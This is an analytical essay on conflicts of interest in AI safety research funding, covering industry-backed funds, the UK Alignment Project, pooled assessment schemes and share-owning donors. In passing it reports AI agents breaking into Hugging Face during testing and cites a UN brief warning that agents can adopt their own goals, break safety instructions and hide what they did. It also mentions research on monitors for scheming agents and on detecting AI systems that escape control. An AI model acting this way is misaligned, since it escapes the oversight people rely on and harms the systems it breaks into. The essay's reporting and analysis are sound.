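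The fund's second round, in late 2024, was open and offered up to $600,000 for a project on cybersecurity and up to $500,000 for one on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The cybersecurity call, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), promised that the fund was independent of its funders and that their critics could still win grants. The football league's objection to Robert Stern shows why such a promise is worth putting in writing. Both calls favoured open publication and asked applicants to give safety or privacy reasons for any limits on it.

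Other conditions were more restrictive. Projects could last no more than a year, and the fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed, probably because outsiders can rarely access other models. But the second condition excluded research on one of the most useful questions, whether a company should release a particular model.

#### The handover to the Forum

On 12 May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing. It blamed a financial crisis caused by less upcoming work and poor funding conditions for American non-profits, and did not mention any dispute over AI. The Forum has managed the fund directly since that summer.

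The Forum is much closer to the payers than Meridian was. Its income comes from member companies' fees, and their representatives make up its operating board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. The annual report lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and at least four of them work on policy or public affairs. With this change, the AI Safety Fund stopped being a funding intermediary and became a trade association's own programme. Because the fund kept its name, readers of a paper that acknowledges it have to check the grant's date to know which arrangement applied.

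The Frontier Model Forum took over the AI Safety Fund from Meridian in the middle of the second round. Applicants had submitted proposals by the end of January 2025, and in November the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 of them. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says they were chosen from more than 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process", but doesn't identify the reviewers. Meridian's reviewers may have ranked the proposals before Meridian closed, or the Forum may have restarted the review.

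The winners do not appear to have been chosen for being friendly to the companies. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Either project could produce results that a developer would dislike. Judging by their titles, however, almost all of the 11 projects measure what models can do or build tools to control them. None examines how developers decide to release a model or people who come to depend on a chatbot.

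The calls had not asked for studies of people, and the companies' interests are only one possible reason. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, who broadly agreed that the field needs more evidence on how AI affects people. The main obstacles they reported were a lack of time, funding and access to participants. But researchers with a technical background tended to value studies of people less, so a panel of technical experts might have left such studies out even without considering commercial interests.

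A copy of the AI Safety Fund's transition notice presents the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. The connection is useful in one way, because the Forum's staff probably know which tests the developers lack, but a firewall is meant to limit that kind of connection. An intermediary's founders can plan for its administrator's collapse by naming a successor with no ties to the payers, or by arranging for any unspent money to go to a public research council. Meridian's case shows that such a plan is necessary even when the payers behave well, because an administrator can fail for reasons unrelated to them.

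The two rounds used about $9.2 million of the $12 million total reported in the annual report, so at most $2.8 million is left to protect, before administrative costs. The Frontier Model Forum has earmarked it for narrow projects on "urgent bottlenecks", according to its *AI Safety Fund* page.

#### Results that may be dangerous to publish

Funders of AI research sometimes have a good reason to hold back results. A paper that explained in detail how a chatbot helped a novice grow a virus could help others do the same. The fund paid the company Nemesys Insights to write about 1,000 prompts that test whether models will help with bacterial weapons, and Nemesys could not release them until after a review of the hazards.

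The Frontier Model Forum took more care over a laboratory study it funded with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The study compared how well two groups of novices carried out a laboratory procedure, one with an AI model's help and the other with only the internet. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the findings and decide whether and when to release them.

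This is better than letting the companies paying for the research decide. But a company might also dislike the same finding for commercial reasons, and outsiders could not tell why it was withheld. A board could reduce suspicion by always publishing the question and a one-line answer, such as whether the model helped, while withholding the methods.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The first funders included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, a Canadian government institute and several charities. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total rose to £27 million. The Institute announced its first 60 grants, in eight countries, at the same time. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK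 government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about a fifth of the total, and the companies' combined share is presumably larger.

#### Who chooses

The Institute set the research priorities with guidance from outside advisers. In the first round, its researchers read the initial applications, then spent several weeks helping the shortlisted teams improve their proposals. A separate panel assessed the final versions, and a selection board made the decisions. Researchers who had helped a team could not sit on the panel, a rule much like the Health Effects Institute's separation of oversight from review.

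This arrangement has a gap because, under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already funders when the Institute wrote this. If a developer scored a proposal to look for faults in its own models, it would be helping to choose the researchers it pays, whatever the panel thought. The guidance permits this but is not evidence that any company did it.

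OpenAI has said that its contribution will not influence which projects are chosen and only allows more good teams to be funded, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The timetable supports this for the first round, because the Institute had planned to notify the winners in November 2025, three months before it announced OpenAI's money. The Institute could guard against company influence by barring companies from scoring, or at least by publishing their scores.

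Because the field is small, conflicts of interest also arise from individuals' ties to AI developers. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the project's advisers, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The advisers guide the direction of the research but do not award grants, and the field would lose a lot if it excluded everyone with such ties. However, the UK AI Security Institute's list of advisers gives only his university post, and it should also include his OpenAI board seat.

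#### Ownership, publication and payment

Researchers own what they produce. The Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). This could let the companies use the results too, which is arguably the aim, since alignment methods do little good unless developers adopt them.

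The Alignment Project's rules on publication are vaguer. When applicants asked whether funders would have to approve their papers, the Institute said that would depend on the project and its source of funding. Projects backed by venture capital might face limits on publishing commercially sensitive information. Interphone's researchers, by contrast, knew from the start that no funder could block a paper.

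The Institute pays monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on agreed milestones. Governments often pay this way to prevent waste, but it gives whoever approves the milestones regular influence over the work. It therefore matters that the approver is normally a government official and not a company. However, the funding agreement is between the university and "the funder(s)", and if a company signed one directly, this would remove much of the separation between the company and the researchers.

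#### The government's own interest

A government can counterbalance companies only where its interests differ from theirs. In its announcement, the British government described AI as a technology that "rewires public services and drives national renewal", so it has its own reasons to hope the technology is safe. It also fears losing control of powerful systems, a danger described openly in the project's founding documents. The government and the developers therefore both want alignment research to succeed. A proposal likely to conclude that nobody should build a certain kind of system yet would be a harder test, because both might prefer not to fund it.

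The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project may not continue. In February 2026 the government expected a second round, but by August the Institute said on the project's page that applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The money may have run out, since the same page lists more than £27 million in first-round awards.

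### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

An earlier program that combined public and company money drew a broader objection. In 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation jointly promised up to $20 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. The Foundation ran its usual peer review, and Amazon had no part in choosing which projects received funding.

Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, a column in Nature, that the Foundation was lending Amazon the legitimacy of its review process and weakening public research as a counterweight to industry-funded research. The Foundation's control of selection is a good answer to the charge that Amazon would pick friendly researchers, but it doesn't address Benkler's objection, because Amazon would gain more credibility from an honest process than from a rigged one.

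His objection also applies to the Alignment Project, and it is hard to meet without giving up the money. Its seriousness depends on what the public funder would have done without Amazon's share. Lending Amazon some credibility may be justified if the company's money paid for good studies that nobody else would have funded, but the public funder got very little in return if it could have paid for everything itself.

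### The arrangements compared

Some developers award grants themselves, without an intermediary. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, which had recently released two models, offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for training models further. The topics in the company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) are sensible, and some, such as how much harm a determined attacker could do with a released model, could produce results that are awkward for the company. But the company suggests the topics, chooses the recipients and funds them with credits for its own product.

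| | Sets the agenda | Selects projects | Controls publication | Can end the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund under Meridian | Payers set the main subject, Meridian wrote the calls | Meridian, with advisers who included company experts | Researchers, with limits for dangerous results | Payers, once the initial sum is spent |
| AI Safety Fund under the Forum | Forum | Forum, with unnamed reviewers | Researchers, with limits for dangerous results | Forum, which its member companies oversee |
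| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute, with advisers | Independent panel and selection board, though funders may also score | Depends on the project and the funder | The Institute for a current grant, each funder for later rounds |
| Thinking Machines grants | Company, though researchers may propose other topics | Company | Depends on the company's grant terms | Company |

Thinking Machines is ahead of the others in that its models have *open weights*, meaning anyone can download the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A researcher who loses the company's credits can therefore keep studying the same model on another computer, which is not possible with a closed model, even with a generous grant.

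### Access that the payer can refuse

AI researchers rely more on developers than tobacco or mobile phone researchers relied on companies in those industries. A chemist could buy cigarettes to test, and phone researchers could buy handsets, although they needed operators' help to get call records. In most cases, shielding research funds from developers' control does not affect AI researchers' dependence on them.

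| What researchers need | A question it would help to answer | How a developer could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of a released model | Does it give dangerous advice? | Close the account or withdraw the model |
| Permission to train the model further | How easily can someone remove its safeguards? | Offer this only for weaker models |
| The model's weights | What happens inside the model when it deceives someone? | Keep them secret |
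| Records of real use | How often do users come to harm? | Cite users' privacy |
| Models still in development | Is this one safe to release? | Cite security or trade secrets |

Suppose an intermediary holds $25 million that no company can take back, and one of its grantees finds that a popular model gives dangerous advice to teenagers. The developer cannot withdraw the grant, but it can decline to provide usage records for the follow-up study. It could give a good reason, such as privacy, and other researchers would notice the refusal. In the earlier model of renewal, the finding still carries an expected loss even though the money is safe, because access also has value and the developer can decide whether to renew it.

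Donated computing power creates a similar dependence. The Alignment Project offers its grantees cloud computing, some of it supplied by Amazon Web Services, and credits for using commercial models. Credits cost the seller little and can be worth a lot to a university team, but they tie the team's work to the donor's products. Cash would let the team choose another supplier.

Even a government body like the UK AI Security Institute needs access to developers' models. The Institute advertises "priority access to top models" to prospective staff. If developers grant that access voluntarily, the Institute has a reason to stay on good terms with them that is unrelated to the £5.6 million.

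Some safety research does not require AI developers' permission. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes ways to use public or semi-public evidence to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. One is to collect conversations users have posted online and search them for deception. An observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents this way. But Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the most revealing records, such as developers' internal logs, are private, and that public evidence alone is not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

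An intermediary could negotiate access to models and records as well as funding. The founding agreement could list which ones grantees may use, guarantee access for the length of each project, and let an outside arbitrator decide whether a refusal on privacy or security grounds is justified. The intermediary could also hold the accounts in its own name so that the developer would not know which team was using each one, though the developer might still guess from the team's questions to the model. For records and unreleased models, a law requiring access would be more reliable than a contract, just as a levy is more reliable than a donation.

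### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Critics often compare technology companies with tobacco companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) argues at length that both industries funded academics partly to look responsible and to influence the questions researchers ask. The AI Safety Fund gives the comparison some support, because its funders picked a subject that suited them and outside experts made the fund more respectable than a company programme would have been.

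The comparison with tobacco is poor in other ways. Cigarette makers could not remove the danger and keep the product, so they had little to gain from learning that smoking caused cancer. An AI developer can often fix a fault that a researcher finds, and customers do not want a model that deceives them. Developers therefore have an interest in accurate answers to many safety questions, much as drug companies seem to have an interest in accurate results from animal tests. That interest is weaker when the answer would be to delay a product or not build it, and the tobacco comparison is reasonable for those questions.

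Unlike tobacco companies, which denied that their products were dangerous, AI developers acknowledge dangers in theirs. The Forum warns in its annual report that the most advanced models could amplify biological threats and introduce new ones. This counts in the developers' favour, but less than it might seem to, because a company that is frank about a possible future catastrophe can still say much less about harm its chatbot has recently caused.

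Universities and journals can refuse all tobacco money because scientists can study cigarettes without the industry's help. But if AI researchers refused all dealings with developers, they would lose most of their ability to examine closed models, leaving that work to the developers themselves.

Nobody has published anything from an AI fund that resembles the tobacco lawyers' letters about special projects. But those letters became public only about 40 years after the tobacco companies set up their research committee. The AI Safety Fund is three years old, so the absence of scandal is weak evidence of its independence.

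### A pooled fund for independent assessments

Developers also pay outside organisations to assess particular models, often just before release. Many of these assessors are small, and losing one big client could ruin them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares their position with that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, and it missed or ignored the fraud that destroyed the company.

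As a remedy, Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each large developer would contribute, for example, 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, leading companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million annually. A single $50 million contribution would be about four times all the money the AI Safety Fund has ever had.

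The fund, and not the developer, would choose and pay the assessor. Koivula and Tlaie propose several rules to go with this:

- An independent non-profit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This also reduces the risk of breaking competition law when rivals pool their money.
- Assessors must meet published standards, including a record of testing models and good security of their own.
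- An assessor that works with one developer must give way to another after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in Britain must.
- Assessors get enough access to do the job, through secure systems that protect the developer's secrets.
- Assessors can report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face penalties.

Longer-term proposals include formal accreditation, lower insurance premiums for companies that pass a credible assessment, and laws that make developers liable for harm.

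Several features of this plan address problems that caused earlier programmes to fail. A fixed formula makes it harder for a company to cut its payments gradually after bad news. Rotation limits the loyalty that grows between an assessor and a client. The rule on retaliation is unusual and valuable because it covers access and future contracts as well as money.

Pooling also helps because the payers compete with each other, a point Koivula and Tlaie do not spell out. If an assessor finds a serious fault in one company's model, the other companies lose nothing and may gain customers. Suppose six developers contribute equally to a $25 million budget, and an unwelcome finding lowers the affected company's chance of renewing its contribution from 90 to 50 per cent. The fund's expected loss is 0.4 × $25 million ÷ 6, or about $1.7 million, compared with $10 million if that company were the only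 payer.

Sharing the funding among rival developers does not protect research when a finding hurts all of them, such as a conclusion that no current method could make the most capable models safe to release. Rival companies are therefore a weaker check than a regulator that funds research alongside industry, as the Environmental Protection Agency does at the Health Effects Institute.

The plan's main weakness is that joining would be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and they cite Meridian's independent management as a precedent. But when their article appeared at the end of July 2025, Meridian was already closing and the Forum had taken over management of the AI Safety Fund. If the new fund were an expansion of that one, it would first have to take the money out of the Forum's control again.

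### Dependence at one remove

A more basic objection is that any such body only makes the assessor's dependence on the developer indirect. The assessor needs the fund's approval instead of OpenAI's, but the fund still needs OpenAI's money. The risk that OpenAI won't renew its funding could therefore lead the fund's managers to avoid assessors with a reputation for harsh reports.

After interviewing 14 experts, Bollinger and colleagues called for a monitoring body independent of AI developers, and they ranked sustained funding from outside the industry above every other structural change they considered. They studied how to detect AI systems that have slipped out of control, and a finding in that area could lead to the shutdown of a company's main product. The case for avoiding company money is strongest for such research and weaker for a study comparing two safeguards, since the developer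 would also like to know which works better.

Researchers paid through a fund still depend on AI developers' money, but the fund makes it harder for a company to punish one of them. A company that pays researchers directly can drop the one who annoyed it and keep the rest, whereas a company that pays into a fund with 11 grantees can punish one only by publicly withdrawing its money from all 11. A company that cares about its reputation will be less willing to do that. The benefit depends on the fund's managers, who can still drop a single grantee quietly, so they need fixed terms of office and a duty to publish their reasons when they refuse a renewal.

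If AI developers had to pay a levy, they could no longer threaten to stop paying, although they could still refuse access. No country in this comparison has such a levy for AI safety research. Bollinger and colleagues think philanthropists could fund a monitoring body immediately, though some foundations got their wealth from shares in AI companies.

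## Foundations whose wealth comes from AI company shares

Foundations and individual donors pay for much AI safety research. Some of these donors own shares in AI developers, so they have more to give when the companies do well. The companies do not choose the projects, so they lack the most obvious way to influence the research. But a donor with shares could lose money if the research led to stricter rules. The field is also small enough that donors, researchers and company staff often know one another.

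### Who holds the money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In Tuna's account, published by Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, the couple chose not to hire staff for their own foundation, Good Ventures. Instead, they worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell on a separate project whose research other donors could also use.

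Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it had given away $7 billion and was on track for $2 billion in 2026. These sums cover global health, farm animals and other causes as well as AI safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical newsletter essay, estimates that Coefficient has given about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 30 to 40 per cent of all the funding it could trace. The estimate is rough, and the essay elsewhere wrongly gives the same figure as Coefficient's total across all causes.

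Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an online reference page, gives estimates of his stake from 0.8 to 2.5 per cent. If the lowest estimate is right and he had kept the shares, they were worth about $12 billion when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and the two have almost identical boards. The foundation has pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, according to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a debate between Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford.

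Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and some staff have made their own pledges. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price.

### What the stock market listings change

Shares in a private company are hard to sell. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in a single organised sale. A stock market listing lets shareholders sell to anyone, but Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Most of the new money will therefore arrive later. OpenAI was also planning a listing, and Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected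 the two companies to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

Berger thinks the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors might together have $400 billion for charity, about half of it at the foundation. Spending 10 per cent a year would amount to $40 billion, and spending 5 per cent, the minimum for American private foundations, would amount to $20 billion. Reich pointed out that in earlier booms wealthy people gave only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, which would be $6 billion at most. He worries that new donors will leave their money in *donor-advised funds*, accounts that bring an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for spending. Berger replied that such funds seem to pay out about 20 per cent a year on average. Neither estimated how much would go to AI safety.

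The amounts also depend on share prices. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion in early 2026, and by the listing it was worth $112 billion. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would now reduce its value by about $11 billion. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations. A non-profit that hopes for some of this money has a reason to want the shares to rise, even before it receives any.

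### Whether these funders are intermediaries

None of the existing funders quite fits the definition of a funding intermediary.

| Funder | Source of the money | Who chooses the research | Is it an intermediary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly one couple's fortune, partly in Anthropic shares | Coefficient's staff, who advise the donors | Not strictly, because no developer pays it |
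| OpenAI Foundation | A stake in OpenAI | The foundation, whose board is almost the same as the company's | No, because the people in charge also run the company |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | Their own shares | Each donor, or a grantmaker the donor picks | No, but the grantmaker may work like one |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Shares from the company | Depends on its rules | Yes, if independent experts choose |

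The OpenAI Foundation is the easiest case to judge, because a board member who also serves on the company's board cannot be independent of the company, even if the foundation has good staff and charitable aims. This may matter little for grants on disease or poverty, but it matters much more when a grantee also tests OpenAI's models. In April 2026, one team at the non-profit SecureBio was assessing GPT-5.5 while another, which works on detecting outbreaks, was seeking a grant from the foundation. The teams have separate leaders and budgets, but both would suffer if SecureBio ran short of money.

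Coefficient is harder to classify. It connects wealthy donors with researchers much as an intermediary connects companies with researchers, but the definition excludes it because its donors are individuals. It still warrants the same scrutiny, since someone with $12 billion in a company's shares may care more about its profits than most of its employees do.

### Instruction, financial interest and social closeness

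*Instruction* means a company or donor tells a funder or researcher what to do. The tobacco lawyers did this when they approved special projects, and a firewall mainly protects against it.

*Financial interest* can influence a donor's grants without anyone giving instructions. Suppose a donor owns $15 billion of a developer's shares, and a technical study has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to rules that cut the share price by a tenth. The study's expected cost to the donor is $1.5 million, which a billionaire might not notice. If a campaign to halt the development of advanced AI has a 1 in 100 chance of success, and success would halve the share price, its expected cost is $75 million. The figures are invented, but they suggest that shares are less likely to distort an ordinary study than to distort the donor's choice between funding studies and funding people who want the companies to stop.

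Even then, a donor may not decide on financial grounds. One who plans to give the shares away and believes that AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to fund the campaign if it seems likely to help.

*Social closeness* covers friendships, marriages, shared offices, past and future jobs, and common beliefs. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. Many people at Anthropic and at the groups that assess it belong to *effective altruism*, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where donations do the most good. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival developers combined.

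People who share a worldview can make the same mistake even when none of them is trying to please the others. If assessors and developers both believe that careful companies should build powerful AI before careless ones do, neither group is likely to spend much time asking whether the careful companies should stop.

Anthropic's own rules show how hard these links are to separate. In February 2026, Karnofsky led a revision of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles risks from more capable models. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky then observed that many employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A non-profit that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore appear to satisfy the rule while relying on donations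 from people who own them.

### Redwood Research and OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient had granted $36 million in November 2025.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's revenue, according to its tax filings, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may only reflect the timing of grants, but it shows how much one grant can matter. An organisation with so few donors has good reason to think about what its main donor wants, so the threat of non-renewal exists even when that donor is a foundation rather than a company.

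There is no public evidence that a company or donor told Redwood what to find. Coefficient's main donor has reportedly owned shares in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, so a damaging report on OpenAI might have helped his investment, or hurt it if investors decided that nobody's agents were safe. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and also investigated the breach, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. This finding was bad news for OpenAI, but it cannot show how a group funded by Anthropic's shareholders would report equally bad news about Anthropic.

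Redwood has had close ties to its funder, Open Philanthropy. In the early 2020s, one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board, another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and many Open Philanthropy staff worked in an office that Redwood ran. These ties raise doubts about whether Redwood had to compete for its grants on equal terms, but they are weaker grounds for thinking that it would be lenient toward OpenAI.

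Berger told Smith that safety organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". If he is right, the realistic alternatives in July were an investigator paid by OpenAI or fewer outside investigators. A government team would in theory have been better placed, but Berger says government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

### The conflicts on the United Nations panel

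The UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who are meant to be independent. The panel published its first brief, on the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September 2026. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an article on the British news site Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest.

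Acknowledging a conflict of interest does not mean admitting bias, and the brief was blunt. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It added that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. The warning was unwelcome to Anthropic's investors as well as OpenAI's because it applied to how developers in general train agents.

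A sceptic could answer that some of those investors also fund AI safety, a field that gains attention and money from alarming findings. Industry critics who think the danger is exaggerated already make this complaint about Coefficient. Readers can therefore suspect the same donor of wanting reassuring findings to protect its shares or alarming ones to promote its cause. Almost any conclusion would suit one of these interests, so a report's tone is poor evidence of its independence, and readers need to know how the panel manages conflicts of interest.

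The panel had made itself vulnerable to this criticism. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had complained in July that its preliminary report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not disclose how much each had given or how the panel handled their interests. Governments could not agree on detailed operating rules when they created the panel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The UN's climate panel, by contrast, answers to a meeting of all its member states, which sets rules on conflicts of interest.

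Some members have a more direct link to the industry than any foundation grant. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft among them. These companies pay their salaries and could, in principle, give them instructions. But readers have known about these jobs since February and can allow for them more easily than for a donor's investments.

### What the critics say, and the replies

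Critics of share-owning donors mostly object to what these donors don't fund. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal is consistent with share prices driving decisions, but also with Coefficient's staff honestly thinking that a pause was unachievable or that the group was ineffective. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, a view people can hold without owning shares.

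The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety group whose request for $1 million Coefficient turned down, said the field has "effectively one big funder", which researchers must convince. His disappointment may colour his account, but a single funder's blind spots do become the field's, whether or not its donors own Anthropic shares.

Coefficient has conceded much of this. In an October 2025 post it acknowledged its large share of AI safety funding and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Berger also rejects the idea that it is an arm of Anthropic's donors, telling Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". His denial is fair for now, because Coefficient's money still comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, but Anthropic's executives reportedly favour Coefficient and may soon become major donors.

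SaferAI, which rates companies on how they manage risk, provides the best example of a finding against a donor's financial interest. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and is an observer on Anthropic's board. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI, including on its rating method. Yet SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

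Anthropic has nevertheless consistently ranked first. It may deserve to, and someone with no tie to the company could settle whether it does by reapplying SaferAI's published method and comparing the rankings. But customers and regulators probably care more about the ranking than the score, so the downgrades hurt Tallinn less than they might seem to.

### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it is often incomplete. Thanking Coefficient in a paper does not disclose that Coefficient's main donor may own part of Anthropic. Grantees would also need to name the foundation's largest donors and those donors' holdings in any company the paper discusses. Part of this is practical, since Transformer named Coefficient as its main funder in the same paragraph of its article that described Karnofsky's ties to Coefficient. But Transformer also found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and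 MIRI, three non-profits in the field, had no published policy on donations from developers' staff.

Recusal, in which people with a conflict stay out of a decision, works best for social ties and cannot remove a conflict created by the foundation's own endowment. For example, Coefficient could exclude a grantmaker married to an Anthropic employee from decisions about groups that assess Anthropic. But only a few dozen people worldwide make grants in AI safety, so strict recusal might leave nobody who understood the proposals.

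A grantee can also refuse the money. METR takes none from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and says it has been stricter in practice. A less well-known group would find it harder to fund itself under this policy. Even with the policy, METR can test unreleased models only if the developers agree.

Selling the shares removes the financial interest. American donors can give shares to charity without paying tax on the gain, and the charity can then sell them and hold a broad mix of investments. The charity has to make that sale for the interest to end. Moskovitz and Tuna reportedly moved $500 million of their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in November 2025, so they can no longer profit personally from those shares. But if the vehicle keeps them, it will still have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

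A foundation that sold its Anthropic shares in February 2026 would have missed a roughly threefold or greater rise in their value by November, money that could have paid for a great deal of research. The OpenAI Foundation could not quickly sell a quarter of a company as large as OpenAI without pushing down the share price. A fixed, pre-announced timetable would let both foundations sell gradually and prevent suspicion that they had sold because a grantee had told them about a dangerous model.

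More donors will help only if their interests differ. If a hundred Anthropic employees replaced Moskovitz as Coefficient's main source of money, no single donor could end a grant, but all of them would lose money from the same bad news about Anthropic. Adding money from the OpenAI Foundation would not protect a research group that concluded both companies should stop, and a fund shared by rival developers has the same limit. Such a group would need donors with no AI shares. METR has found some, including the Pew Charitable Trusts.

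Public money avoids the conflict of interest that shares create, although governments have their own hopes for AI, and officials can be as close to companies as foundation staff are. Public money is also sometimes combined with private money, as when the US National Science Foundation ran a $10.9 million programme on AI safety with Open Philanthropy. Reich points out that government budgets are far larger than even the new AI fortunes, so public funders could fund research on the questions that donors with shares have most reason to avoid, such as whether a company should release a model or stop building more powerful ones.
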